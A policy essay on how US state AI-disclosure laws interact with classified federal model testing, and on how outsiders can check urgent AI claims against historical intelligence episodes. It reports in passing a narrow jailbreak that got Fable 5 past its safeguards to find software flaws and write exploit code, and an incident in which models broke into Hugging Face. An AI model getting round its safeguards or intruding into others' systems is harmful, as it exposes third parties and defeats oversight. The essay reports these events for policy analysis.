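The company is free to tell California about its February test, because the federal government neither owns nor controls that work, and it will probably have to do so eventually. If it uses the model in-house and has assessed the catastrophic risk of doing so, it must send a summary of that assessment to the Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. If it releases the model in June, it must publish a summary of the results. If it cancels the release, it doesn't have to publish anything, and the finding may stay in a state file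 that few people can open.

The duty to report also depends on what the model can do by itself. SB 53 counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A finding that the model helps an ordinary criminal hack five times faster might alarm the NSA but fall outside the state law.

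In this example the state loses little, because the company's finding matches the government's. It would lose much more if the company's test had missed the skill and the NSA's had found it, because California would then receive only the reassuring result. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the company could break state law by repeating its reassurance and federal law by correcting it. Its safest course would be to say nothing about hacking, or to delay the release until its own testers had found the skill. If it repeated the reassurance, the state attorney general would probably never find out. Even if the attorney general did, the federal government could invoke the state secrets privilege to keep the NSA's result out of court.

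Three other questions are unsettled:

- **A follow-up test.** The company's engineers might run a new test in April because the NSA's result told them where to look. A report that repeated the NSA's finding would be classified. A report of the company's own measurements probably wouldn't be, but a cautious lawyer would ask the NSA first, which would give the agency an informal veto.
- **An unclassified federal result.** If CAISI found the problem in an unclassified test, the company's freedom to report it would depend on its agreement with CAISI. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a developer and a federal body. A nondisclosure clause that few people have read could therefore cancel a state reporting duty. The core sections of the Illinois law, as the Illinois General Assembly passed them, have no such exception, so the same company might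 have to disclose in Illinois what it could withhold in California.
- **The company's own findings.** The review framework's nondisclosure terms might cover a developer's parallel tests as well as the government's.

An employee could not easily get around these limits. SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff who manage safety risks if they tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger. That would protect an engineer who reported the February test, but not one who revealed the NSA's score.

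### State officials with clearances

Some state officials can lawfully read classified information. Under an executive order that Barack Obama signed in 2010, the Department of Homeland Security runs a clearance programme for state and local officials, mostly at the Secret level. Governors can get access without a background investigation. But every official still needs the agency holding the information to agree that they have a need to know, and most could not see a test score marked Top Secret. State legislators have no general right of access.

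In California and Illinois, the offices that receive companies' reports are well placed to use this channel. California's Office of Emergency Services also leads the state's cybersecurity centre, which coordinates information sharing with federal agencies, according to the statute on CounselStack. In Illinois, the reports go to a homeland security agency. New York's original law named the state's homeland security division, but the amended law relies on the Department of Financial Services. That department has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), but a financial regulator is a less obvious recipient of NSA intelligence.

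The federal government has been slow to share sensitive information with states before. Russian hackers targeted state election systems in 2016, and federal officials did not tell all the affected states until September 2017. The government offered clearances to state election officials, but many were still waiting in February 2018, when it gave them one-day access to attend a classified briefing.

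No public record shows that AI test results have reached a state this way, but such a briefing would be private, so the lack of a record is only weak evidence that none has taken place. According to Mintz (2026), the administration's AI Action Plan called for a centre linking CAISI and the National Cyber Director's office to share warnings about AI threats with critical infrastructure. Warning a power company about a threat is different from giving a regulator test scores, however. CISA, the usual federal contact for state cybersecurity officials, has also lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

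A cleared official who saw an NSA score could use it to decide which parts of a developer's report to read most closely, but she could not cite it in a regulation or explain it to Becker's committee. Her clearance also would not have entitled her to see the review framework while officials were calling it unclassified.

### Can a rule nobody has read override a state law?

Becker has reason to fear preemption. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws. Its four-page proposal has no legal force of its own, according to Gibson Dunn's *Toward a National AI Policy* (2026). Congress has not agreed so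 far, and in 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI regulation.

The review framework is voluntary, so it is unlikely to override state law. In 2020 the Supreme Court said that the Constitution gives priority to federal laws, not to the enforcement priorities or preferences of federal officers. A government lawyer asking a judge to strike down SB 53 would have to identify a federal law that conflicts with it. The threat of such a challenge may still discourage legislators, who can't rule out a conflict with a text they haven't read. But undisclosed terms seem more likely to defeat a state duty through California's own exception for federal contracts.

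A better argument for the federal side than the framework itself is that national security is not a state matter. The Constitution gives defence and foreign affairs mainly to the federal government. States have no intelligence services to judge a foreign threat, and sending test results to 50 capitals would give spies 50 more places to look for them. Companies might also hand over fewer models if they expected state regulators to see the results.

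Courts have sometimes accepted this kind of argument against state disclosure laws. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe in the Nazi era, because it interfered with the president's diplomacy, even though no statute expressly overrode it. However, the vote was 5 to 4, and the president had signed public agreements with foreign governments, so anyone could see what the law interfered with.

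A dispute over phone records is a closer parallel to AI testing. In 2006 officials in several states asked phone companies whether they had given customers' records to the NSA, and the federal government sued to stop them. A federal judge declined in 2007 to block the inquiries outright. In 2008 Congress passed a law that bars states from requiring communications providers to disclose their alleged assistance to intelligence agencies. A company that runs a chatbot might count as a communications provider, and giving the NSA a model to test might count as assistance, though no court seems to have decided either point. If both count, a state could not make a developer say whether the NSA had tested its model.

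These arguments are persuasive for the NSA's scores and test items, but much weaker as a reason to stop states from asking companies about their own tests. An AI-enabled attack on a hospital would be a state emergency as well as a national security problem, because state officials would have to find beds for the patients. The three state laws already accommodate federal concerns by allowing national security redactions.

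Publishing the framework might not help Becker answer his constituents, either. The June shutdown relied on export controls, not the framework. According to Becker, when officials restored access to one model, they first limited it to about 100 organisations named in a non-public annex. To know whether this could happen again, his constituents would need the criteria for using export controls, which may not be in the framework.

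Publishing the federal rules would help the administration reach its aim of a single national standard, at least for incident reports. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of California's reporting rules if it is at least as strict. Illinois has a similar provision, but also requires the federal rules to include independent audits. If states accepted the federal rules, a developer could follow one set of rules instead of several, but state officials would have to read them first.

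## Whether outsiders can check urgency claims without the secret results

Most legislators, regulators and judges are unlikely to see a classified AI score soon, so it matters how much they can find out without one. Officials and companies made several urgent claims in 2026 that are now old enough to test. In April, Anthropic said its Mythos model had found thousands of serious software flaws. In June, the government treated two Anthropic models as too risky for foreigners to use. In November, Anthropic said AI was dramatically speeding up its research. The public record doesn't show that any of these claims relied on the classified benchmark, which officials had until August to build. Outsiders still struggled to check them because companies and agencies withheld other evidence.

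### The June suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that use its models to find and repair software flaws. On Friday evening the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which requires one company to get an export licence without setting a general rule. The requirement covered access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

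The government did not publish the order at the time (Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*). Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a way round Fable's safeguards (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)). But an administration official told Axios that another company had claimed to jailbreak Mythos, according to *Suspending Fable 5 access*. That would be a different finding, since Mythos had fewer safeguards, but the official may have used the wrong name.

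Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, gave a fuller account. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify several software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case Fable wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same work to weaker models. It reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its own Opus 4.8 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit could write it, including Haiku 4.5, the smallest Anthropic model in the test.

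If Anthropic is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Other researchers could test this quickly if they had Amazon's report, because they would need only the weaker models. But Anthropic's account does not include Amazon's prompts or name the software Fable examined, so outsiders have to trust Anthropic's description of its own test.

The government's argument was stronger than the triviality of those flaws suggests. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Since Fable runs on the same model, only its safeguards keep that skill from the public. An official who learned of a way around them within three days of launch could reasonably worry about what else would get through. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide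 range of harmful tasks. The two sides disagreed about how strongly a narrow bypass predicts a broader one, and Amazon's report alone could not have settled that.

Officials restored some American organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 four days later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He wrote on X that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Outsiders can learn very little from these statements about what officials had feared or why they changed their minds.

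Anthropic was more specific, saying it had trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. It also said that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI had been told to pause its public reports, so the public learned the government testers' opinion from the company they had tested. The Commerce Department could have corrected a false account, which makes Anthropic's more believable. But if CAISI thought so highly of the old safeguards, it is harder to see why the models had to go offline that Friday night.

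The claim that the danger required an immediate shutdown looks weak on the public evidence. But most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, and officials may have had intelligence they never disclosed. No one can now test Fable as customers used it on 12 June, because Anthropic changed the safeguards before restoring access.

### The flaws that Mythos found

In April, Anthropic claimed to have found thousands of serious software flaws with an earlier model, Mythos Preview. The company had good reason to withhold the details while the flaws were unpatched, but claims of this kind are unusual because outsiders can expect to check them by a certain date. Researchers customarily report a flaw privately to the software's maintainer and publish it after about 90 days, or sooner if a fix is ready. Many flaws also get a number in a public catalogue, CVE, so outsiders can count them.

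In the first count, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a security firm that tracks software flaws, found only 40 catalogue entries that might have come from Anthropic's researchers. He could tie just one, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, directly to Glasswing, according to a summary on daily.dev. The low count was weak evidence against Anthropic because most of the flaws the company had found were not yet due for publication.

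By late May Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and had published figures that outsiders could examine. The model had rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical in severity. Six independent security firms assessed 1,752 of them and judged 1,587 (91%) to be real and 1,094 (62%) to be as serious as the model had rated them. If the rest resemble that sample, which depends on how Anthropic chose it, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are serious. That would support the claim of "thousands", though more than a third of the model's findings in the sample were false or overstated.

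Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of its findings. When 168 of them were approaching the 90-day deadline, VulnCheck called the next 30 days "the real test" of whether the company would follow its own disclosure policy. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that in November VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. VulnCheck concluded that, after five months, the published data covered a small fraction of the findings and contained many discrepancies. The same review called AI tools like Claude "incredibly valuable" for finding flaws.

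Only about 4% of the flaws in VulnCheck's count were fixed, but this is a poor measure of whether Anthropic told the truth, because volunteers maintain much open-source software and cannot repair thousands of flaws at once. A repair is good evidence that a flaw was real, while the lack of one is weak evidence either way. Outsiders can also check commercial software, where Anthropic pointed to a Palo Alto Networks release with more than five times the usual number of patches. Anyone can count the patches in a release, but outsiders can't tell how many of them came from Mythos.

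Anthropic's other claim in April, that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release, is much harder to test because it depends on what attackers would have done with the model. Two months later the company put Fable, a model with similar skills, on general sale, so it evidently believed that safeguards could make such a model safe enough to sell. But Fable's release doesn't show what would have happened if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview without safeguards.

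### A threshold met by expectation

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. His first concern, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. To check whether he was right, an outsider would need to know how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the improvement came from AI.

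Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, defines a threshold for accelerated AI progress. Anthropic meets it if it observes or expects two years' worth of model progress in one year, measured against the fastest sustained progress it made before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so a speedup that came only from buying more chips would not qualify.

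The announcement came in Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before first selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its general pace and its expectations for later models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

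These statements don't contradict each other, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. Anthropic is also sensible to take expectations into account, because benchmark scores come after the research that produced a model, and a company that waits for them may act too late.

Outsiders can check the wording and the definition in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The company issued new versions in April, May and July 2026 and publishes marked-up copies of the changes, so readers can see whether it has moved the threshold. They cannot check the company's forecast because, as Zinner notes, Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Without an amount or a date, no later result could clearly prove the forecast wrong.

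American law makes Anthropic liable for material falsehoods in its S-1, and the legal protection for forecasts does not cover initial public offerings. But the same law encourages companies to warn too much, because investors who lose money are more likely to sue over a missing warning than an exaggerated one. The filing is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic takes the acceleration seriously, but only weak evidence that its forecast is accurate.

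### What METR saw but could not publish

METR, an outside nonprofit, examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models just before the company declared the threshold met. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

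METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence it could publish was an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on the method. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR also estimated that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but readers cannot judge that figure because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research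 right now*).

METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. This was company secrecy rather than classification. Anthropic could publish the evidence without government approval, and Congress could subpoena it, as Mowshowitz (2026) urged in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

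Anthropic had a serious reason for its redactions. A rival who learned which training methods had worked could copy them, and if fast progress is dangerous, helping everyone else go faster would increase the danger. But a company can give the same reason for hiding evidence that is only awkward. METR had some protection against this because it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Outsiders have no such table when an official alludes to an NSA score.

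METR has also been willing to contradict Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the sample size and question framing of a staff survey. In November, METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, and the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

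In this case the secret information was more alarming than what was public, which is the opposite of what critics usually fear. A safety threshold can encourage a company to understate its progress, because reaching the threshold means extra work. Anthropic's plans at this threshold include recording all critical AI development activity and using AI to search the records for threats from staff or other AI systems. METR has a reason to be polite, since it needs Anthropic's cooperation for its next study, but its criticisms suggest that this hasn't stopped it from speaking out.

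Seeing the evidence did not produce agreement. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it was plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, judged in November that Anthropic had crossed it, which could be true even if those researchers were right about July. Publishing everything would have allowed more people to take part in the debate, though it might not have settled it.

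### Measuring speed from outside

Outsiders working from public information had mostly expected less acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there had been one jump, at Mythos, and no other change in pace. The steady acceleration became clear only when internal models were included. The public did have some evidence of it, because Anthropic had already published an estimate of about 1.7 in the documentation for one of its models.

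Financial data are easier to get but harder to interpret. Todd (2026) found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Combined growth can accelerate even if no company's growth does. For example, if OpenAI had revenue of 90 and grew 3.5-fold a year, while Anthropic had 10 and grew 10-fold, their combined revenue would grow about 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second, because the faster-growing company would make up more of the total.

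Counts of computer code have a similar weakness. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to estimate from this figure how much research had sped up, and acknowledged that some colleagues disagreed. A reader's objection shows why this is difficult. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half thinking, and every idea needs a fixed amount of code. If AI made coding instantaneous, they could spend all their time thinking and have twice as many ideas, which would need only twice as much code. An eightfold rise would mean they are writing far more code per idea, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the extra code is useful.

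METR's time horizons are a better public measure because METR runs the tests itself. A time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. They found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold in a year.

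METR's original estimate in 2025 was a doubling every seven months, or a little over threefold growth in a year. METR had noticed even then that growth among the most recent models was faster, with a doubling about every four months, or eightfold growth in a year. The acceleration since then looks large against the first rate and small against the second. An official could therefore choose a starting date to alarm Congress or to calm it, but outsiders could catch this because the figures are public.

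Critics have also questioned whether the tasks resemble real work. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, 66 of the 170 tasks in METR's earlier set took a person 30 seconds or less, and only seven were complex AI research tasks of at least eight hours. METR's newer tasks are harder, but they still favour work with checkable answers and cannot show how AI is changing research inside a company. For evidence of that, outsiders depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by developers, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*.

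### When a model leaves traces elsewhere

An incident can give outsiders better evidence than a benchmark can, because it may leave records on another organization's computers. The victim of the Hugging Face break-in was an independent company that could have challenged false claims in the reports by OpenAI and the outside researchers. By the end of September, METR's president, Chris Painter, had given the Senate written testimony on the incident and on similar risks across the industry. METR lists the testimony among its publications, and senators could use it in public, unlike a classified briefing.

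The incident reports support the claim that these models broke into a real company. They are less useful for estimating how often other models would do the same. OpenAI also decided which outside researchers to invite. Waiting for incidents is a bad way to check warnings, since warnings are meant to prevent incidents.

Outside researchers can sometimes test a model before anything goes wrong. METR published summaries of its pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 in September. The June summary appeared around the time OpenAI was limiting the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so the public had an independent assessment of that model's abilities while officials kept their own findings private. But METR can do this only if the developer agrees, and it chooses its own questions, so it might test how well a model works alone for long periods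 when the official claim is about attacks on power stations.

### Waiting for a model that anyone can download

Researchers can test an open-weight model without an invitation, running it on their own computers without company oversight and trying to remove its safeguards. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that such models trail the best closed ones at hacking by six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). If that lag holds, researchers can test an alarming claim made in April about a secret model's hacking ability by using a comparable open-weight model in October or November.

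Outsiders can check the April warning about Mythos Preview indirectly, by watching what attackers do with a downloadable model that has the skill claimed for Mythos Preview. This would not establish whether Mythos Preview had that skill in April. But if companies and criminals have had such a model for months and attacks have barely increased, the warning was probably too strong, unless it led defenders to patch their software in time.

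The check also comes too late to inform the original decision. A legislator who has to vote in May cannot wait until November, and by then attackers will have the model too. She can use the result to decide how much to trust the same speaker next time, but faster progress makes it less helpful even for that. If developers now make two years' progress in one, a six-month lag covers as much improvement as a year used to, so outsiders will be testing models much further behind the ones that worry officials.

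Open-weight models offer a faster way to rebut a claim that a danger is new. Anthropic's inclusion of Kimi K2.7 in its June comparison is a good example. If an available model already has the supposedly alarming capability, an outsider can say so that week, provided somebody discloses what the capability is.

### Claims that can be checked and claims that cannot

The table compares the main claims by who held the evidence and when outsiders could test them.

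| Claim | Who held the evidence | When outsiders could check | How it has fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak justified suspending Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at once (June) | The government, Amazon and Anthropic | Partly, from 30 June | Weak on the public evidence |
| Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws (April) | Anthropic, then software maintainers | Gradually, from May | Probably true, though the ledger has discrepancies |
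| Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release (April) | Anthropic | Indirectly, once downloadable models match it | Not yet tested |
| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before (November) | Anthropic and METR | Partly, from 5 November | Plausible, but with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Anthropic expects enough future acceleration to meet its threshold (November) | Anthropic | No date given | Cannot be checked |

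Outsiders can often check a claim about what a model can do now if the model is on sale, because they can pay for access and repeat the task without the NSA's score. But they may need to know which task the speaker means, and in June neither the government nor the companies disclosed enough to identify it.

Only the developer and the testers it admits can use an unreleased model, so outsiders cannot test claims about it themselves. An official score would add most to public knowledge in this case, but officials also have the best security reasons to withhold it, at least until release.

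No test result can settle a claim about how fast AI will progress. Even if the NSA published every score, the scores would cover only hacking, and readers would still have to guess whether the trend would continue. Anthropic has more relevant evidence than anyone, but by its own account it noticed past accelerations only after they happened. Outsiders could reasonably ask for a forecast with a number and a date, such as the index score that Anthropic expects its best model to reach by June 2027, though they would have to wait until then to check it.

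## What happened to earlier urgent claims that rested on secret evidence

The classified AI benchmark is too new for anyone to know whether false claims based on it will be corrected. But American officials have made urgent claims on secret evidence for decades, and declassified records and official inquiries now show what happened to some of them. Officials overestimated Soviet missiles in the late 1950s and Iraqi weapons in 2002. In 2013 they exaggerated how many terrorist plots a surveillance programme had stopped. In 2021 and 2022 they correctly warned that Russia would invade Ukraine.

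### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, a rocket that could carry a nuclear weapon to the United States. The CIA (1957) and other agencies forecast in December that the Soviets would have up to ten by mid-1959, 100 about a year after the first were ready, and 500 within two or three years. Many people in the United States came to fear a "missile gap" that would let the Soviet Union destroy American bombers on the ground.

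Little evidence supported the forecast. Fred Kaplan, a historian of nuclear strategy, traces the number 500 to an earlier forecast of Soviet bombers. When the bombers failed to appear, Air Force analysts applied the same number to missiles. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by the retired CIA analysts Bird and Bird, reprints his account beside a CIA history of the dispute. The table compares the agencies' February 1960 forecast with the number of launchers that analysts later established.

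| Date | Actual launchers | Most agencies' forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The agencies' main forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high, although they made it less than a year and a half ahead.

The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles of its own, gave the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Kaplan writes that other analysts dismissed the low estimates partly because the motive behind them was so obvious, yet those estimates were the closest to the truth. Rival agencies with access to the same secrets did challenge the claim, but their colleagues could not tell whether the challenge had merit or only served the agencies' interests.

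Secrecy also kept critics from learning why the president doubted the missile gap. A former aide told Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat, that the CIA was hiding Soviet missile tests. The aide worked for Convair, which made an American ICBM. Investigators found nothing to support the claim, but Eisenhower would not tell Symington about the U-2 spy planes or the radar in Turkey that gave the CIA its information. Analysts at RAND, a think tank that worked for the Air Force, stopped receiving the joint estimates after 1958 and saw mainly the Air Force's figures. To be cautious, they tested their conclusions against a Soviet force of only 150 missiles, unaware that some agencies expected 50.

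The CIA history describes a closed hearing in January 1960 at which CIA director Allen Dulles told senators that the Air Force expected a larger Soviet force than he did. Kaplan's claim that nobody in the Senate knew how widely the agencies disagreed therefore seems too strong, though the senators had no means of settling the disagreement.

John F. Kennedy said in a 1960 campaign debate that the Soviets would soon have more missiles than the United States. Day points out in *Of myths and missiles* that Dulles had briefed Kennedy in July. But when Kennedy asked how America's own missiles compared, Dulles referred him to the Defense Department. The first American spy satellite did not produce useful quantities of pictures until December, after the election, according to the National Security Archive's *Into Politics With Kennedy and Johnson*. Until then, the Air Force could argue that undetected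 Soviet missiles were in areas nobody had photographed.

Roswell Gilpatric, Kennedy's deputy defence secretary, later told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that he and Defence Secretary Robert McNamara had concluded by February or March 1961 that the missile gap was in America's favour. McNamara told reporters something similar at a background briefing, and the uproar embarrassed the White House. Republicans called the gap the "grand deception of the 1960 campaign", according to Time's *The Missile Gap Flap*. The intelligence agencies took longer to change their estimate, and in June they still put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers. On 6 September General Charles Cabell advised the president that this was probably too high, in *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor, September 6*. Two weeks later the agencies cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, in the State Department's *Strength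 and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. The Air Force disagreed and still estimated about 50.

A newspaper columnist leaked the new estimate within four days. In October Gilpatric announced in a speech that even after a surprise attack, the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviets could strike first (Time printed excerpts in *Our Real Strength*). According to Reeves's *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, Kennedy edited the speech himself because he feared foreign governments believed his campaign rhetoric. The government kept the satellite pictures secret until 1995.

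The correction took almost four years and came from satellites and a Soviet informer, Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, who said that Khrushchev was bluffing. More debate over the old evidence would probably not have settled the matter. The public learned of the correction soon after the agencies revised their estimates, but by then disclosing the truth also helped Kennedy deter Khrushchev.

### The Iraq estimate of October 2002

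In September 2002, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence agencies' joint judgment, on Iraq's weapons. The agencies wrote it in a few weeks because Congress was about to vote on going to war. They also published an unclassified white paper. The table shows how the wording changed between the two, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*.

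| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Making chemical weapons | "We assess that" Iraq has resumed production | Iraq has resumed production |
| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information", but probably at least 100 tons and possibly 500 | Probably a few hundred tons |
| Ways to deliver biological weapons | Bombs, missiles, sprayers and covert operatives | The same, "including potentially against the U.S. homeland" |
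| Drones for biological weapons | The Air Force's intelligence director disagreed | No mention of his disagreement |

Intelligence officials told the committee that they had cut phrases such as "we assess" from the white paper "purely for stylistic reasons", since it would represent the whole government. The officials in charge could not say who had added the reference to the American homeland. Senator Jay Rockefeller noticed that all the changes made Iraq look more dangerous, though each may have had an innocent explanation.

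Members of Congress could read the full estimate before the vote if they went in person, without staff, to the guarded location where it was kept. OODA Loop (2004) relayed a *Washington Post* report that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read past the five-page summary. In a later survey, The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*, 22 senators, less than a quarter of the Senate, said they had read it all, while the offices of 38 said they had not or could not recall. Senators had an obvious reason to say they had read it, though some may have read copies elsewhere.

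Bob Graham, the committee's chairman, did read it. He objected that the white paper left out the dissents, and before the vote he got the CIA to declassify a little more. The newly released material included a judgment that Saddam Hussein was unlikely to attack the United States unless he thought an American attack was coming. Graham voted against the war, which the Senate authorised by 77 to 23.

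More careful reading would have been of limited help, because the secret estimate was wrong too. The Senate committee concluded in July 2004 that the estimate's main judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting" (Kerr, 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). An independent certifier of the kind that might compare a public AI summary with the secret record would have caught the missing caveats, but would have had to question the evidence as well to discover that Iraq had no stockpiles.

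United Nations inspectors were in a better position to do that. They returned to Iraq in November 2002 and made hundreds of visits without finding the stockpiles. In March 2003 the head of the UN's nuclear agency told the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The inspectors had not finished their work and could not prove that Iraq had no weapons when the United States invaded less than two weeks later. In January 2004 the Carnegie Endowment published a comparison of the agencies' claims with the inspectors' findings, which its *Intelligence Failures* (2004) drew on. When the Senate report came out, Carnegie's *Statement on Intelligence Report* (2004) called the failure "evident from open sources for many months".

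The official correction came 21 months after the vote. Even then, the discussion of the white paper in the committee's report was partly blacked out, according to the National Security Archive. In 2006 Senator Ron Wyden complained that officials had overclassified two follow-up reports (Federation of American Scientists' *Iraq Intelligence Reports Are Overclassified, Senators Say*). The committee did not report until 2008 that some of the administration's claims had gone beyond even the faulty intelligence (Arms Control Association's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*).

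### Phone records and the 54 plots

After the attacks of September 2001, the NSA began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. It gathered the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said. From 2006 it did so under secret court orders.

The intelligence committees knew the programme's scope, but many other members of Congress did not. Before Congress renewed the underlying law in 2011, the Justice Department supplied a classified paper that all members could have read. The House Intelligence Committee offered briefings but did not tell other members that the paper was available, so dozens of first-term members voted without a chance to read it. Wyden warned in the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the law, but he could not say what the interpretation was.

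The public found out in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of the court orders. General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, responded that surveillance had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots or similar activities around the world. But that figure also covered a separate programme that collected foreigners' internet messages.

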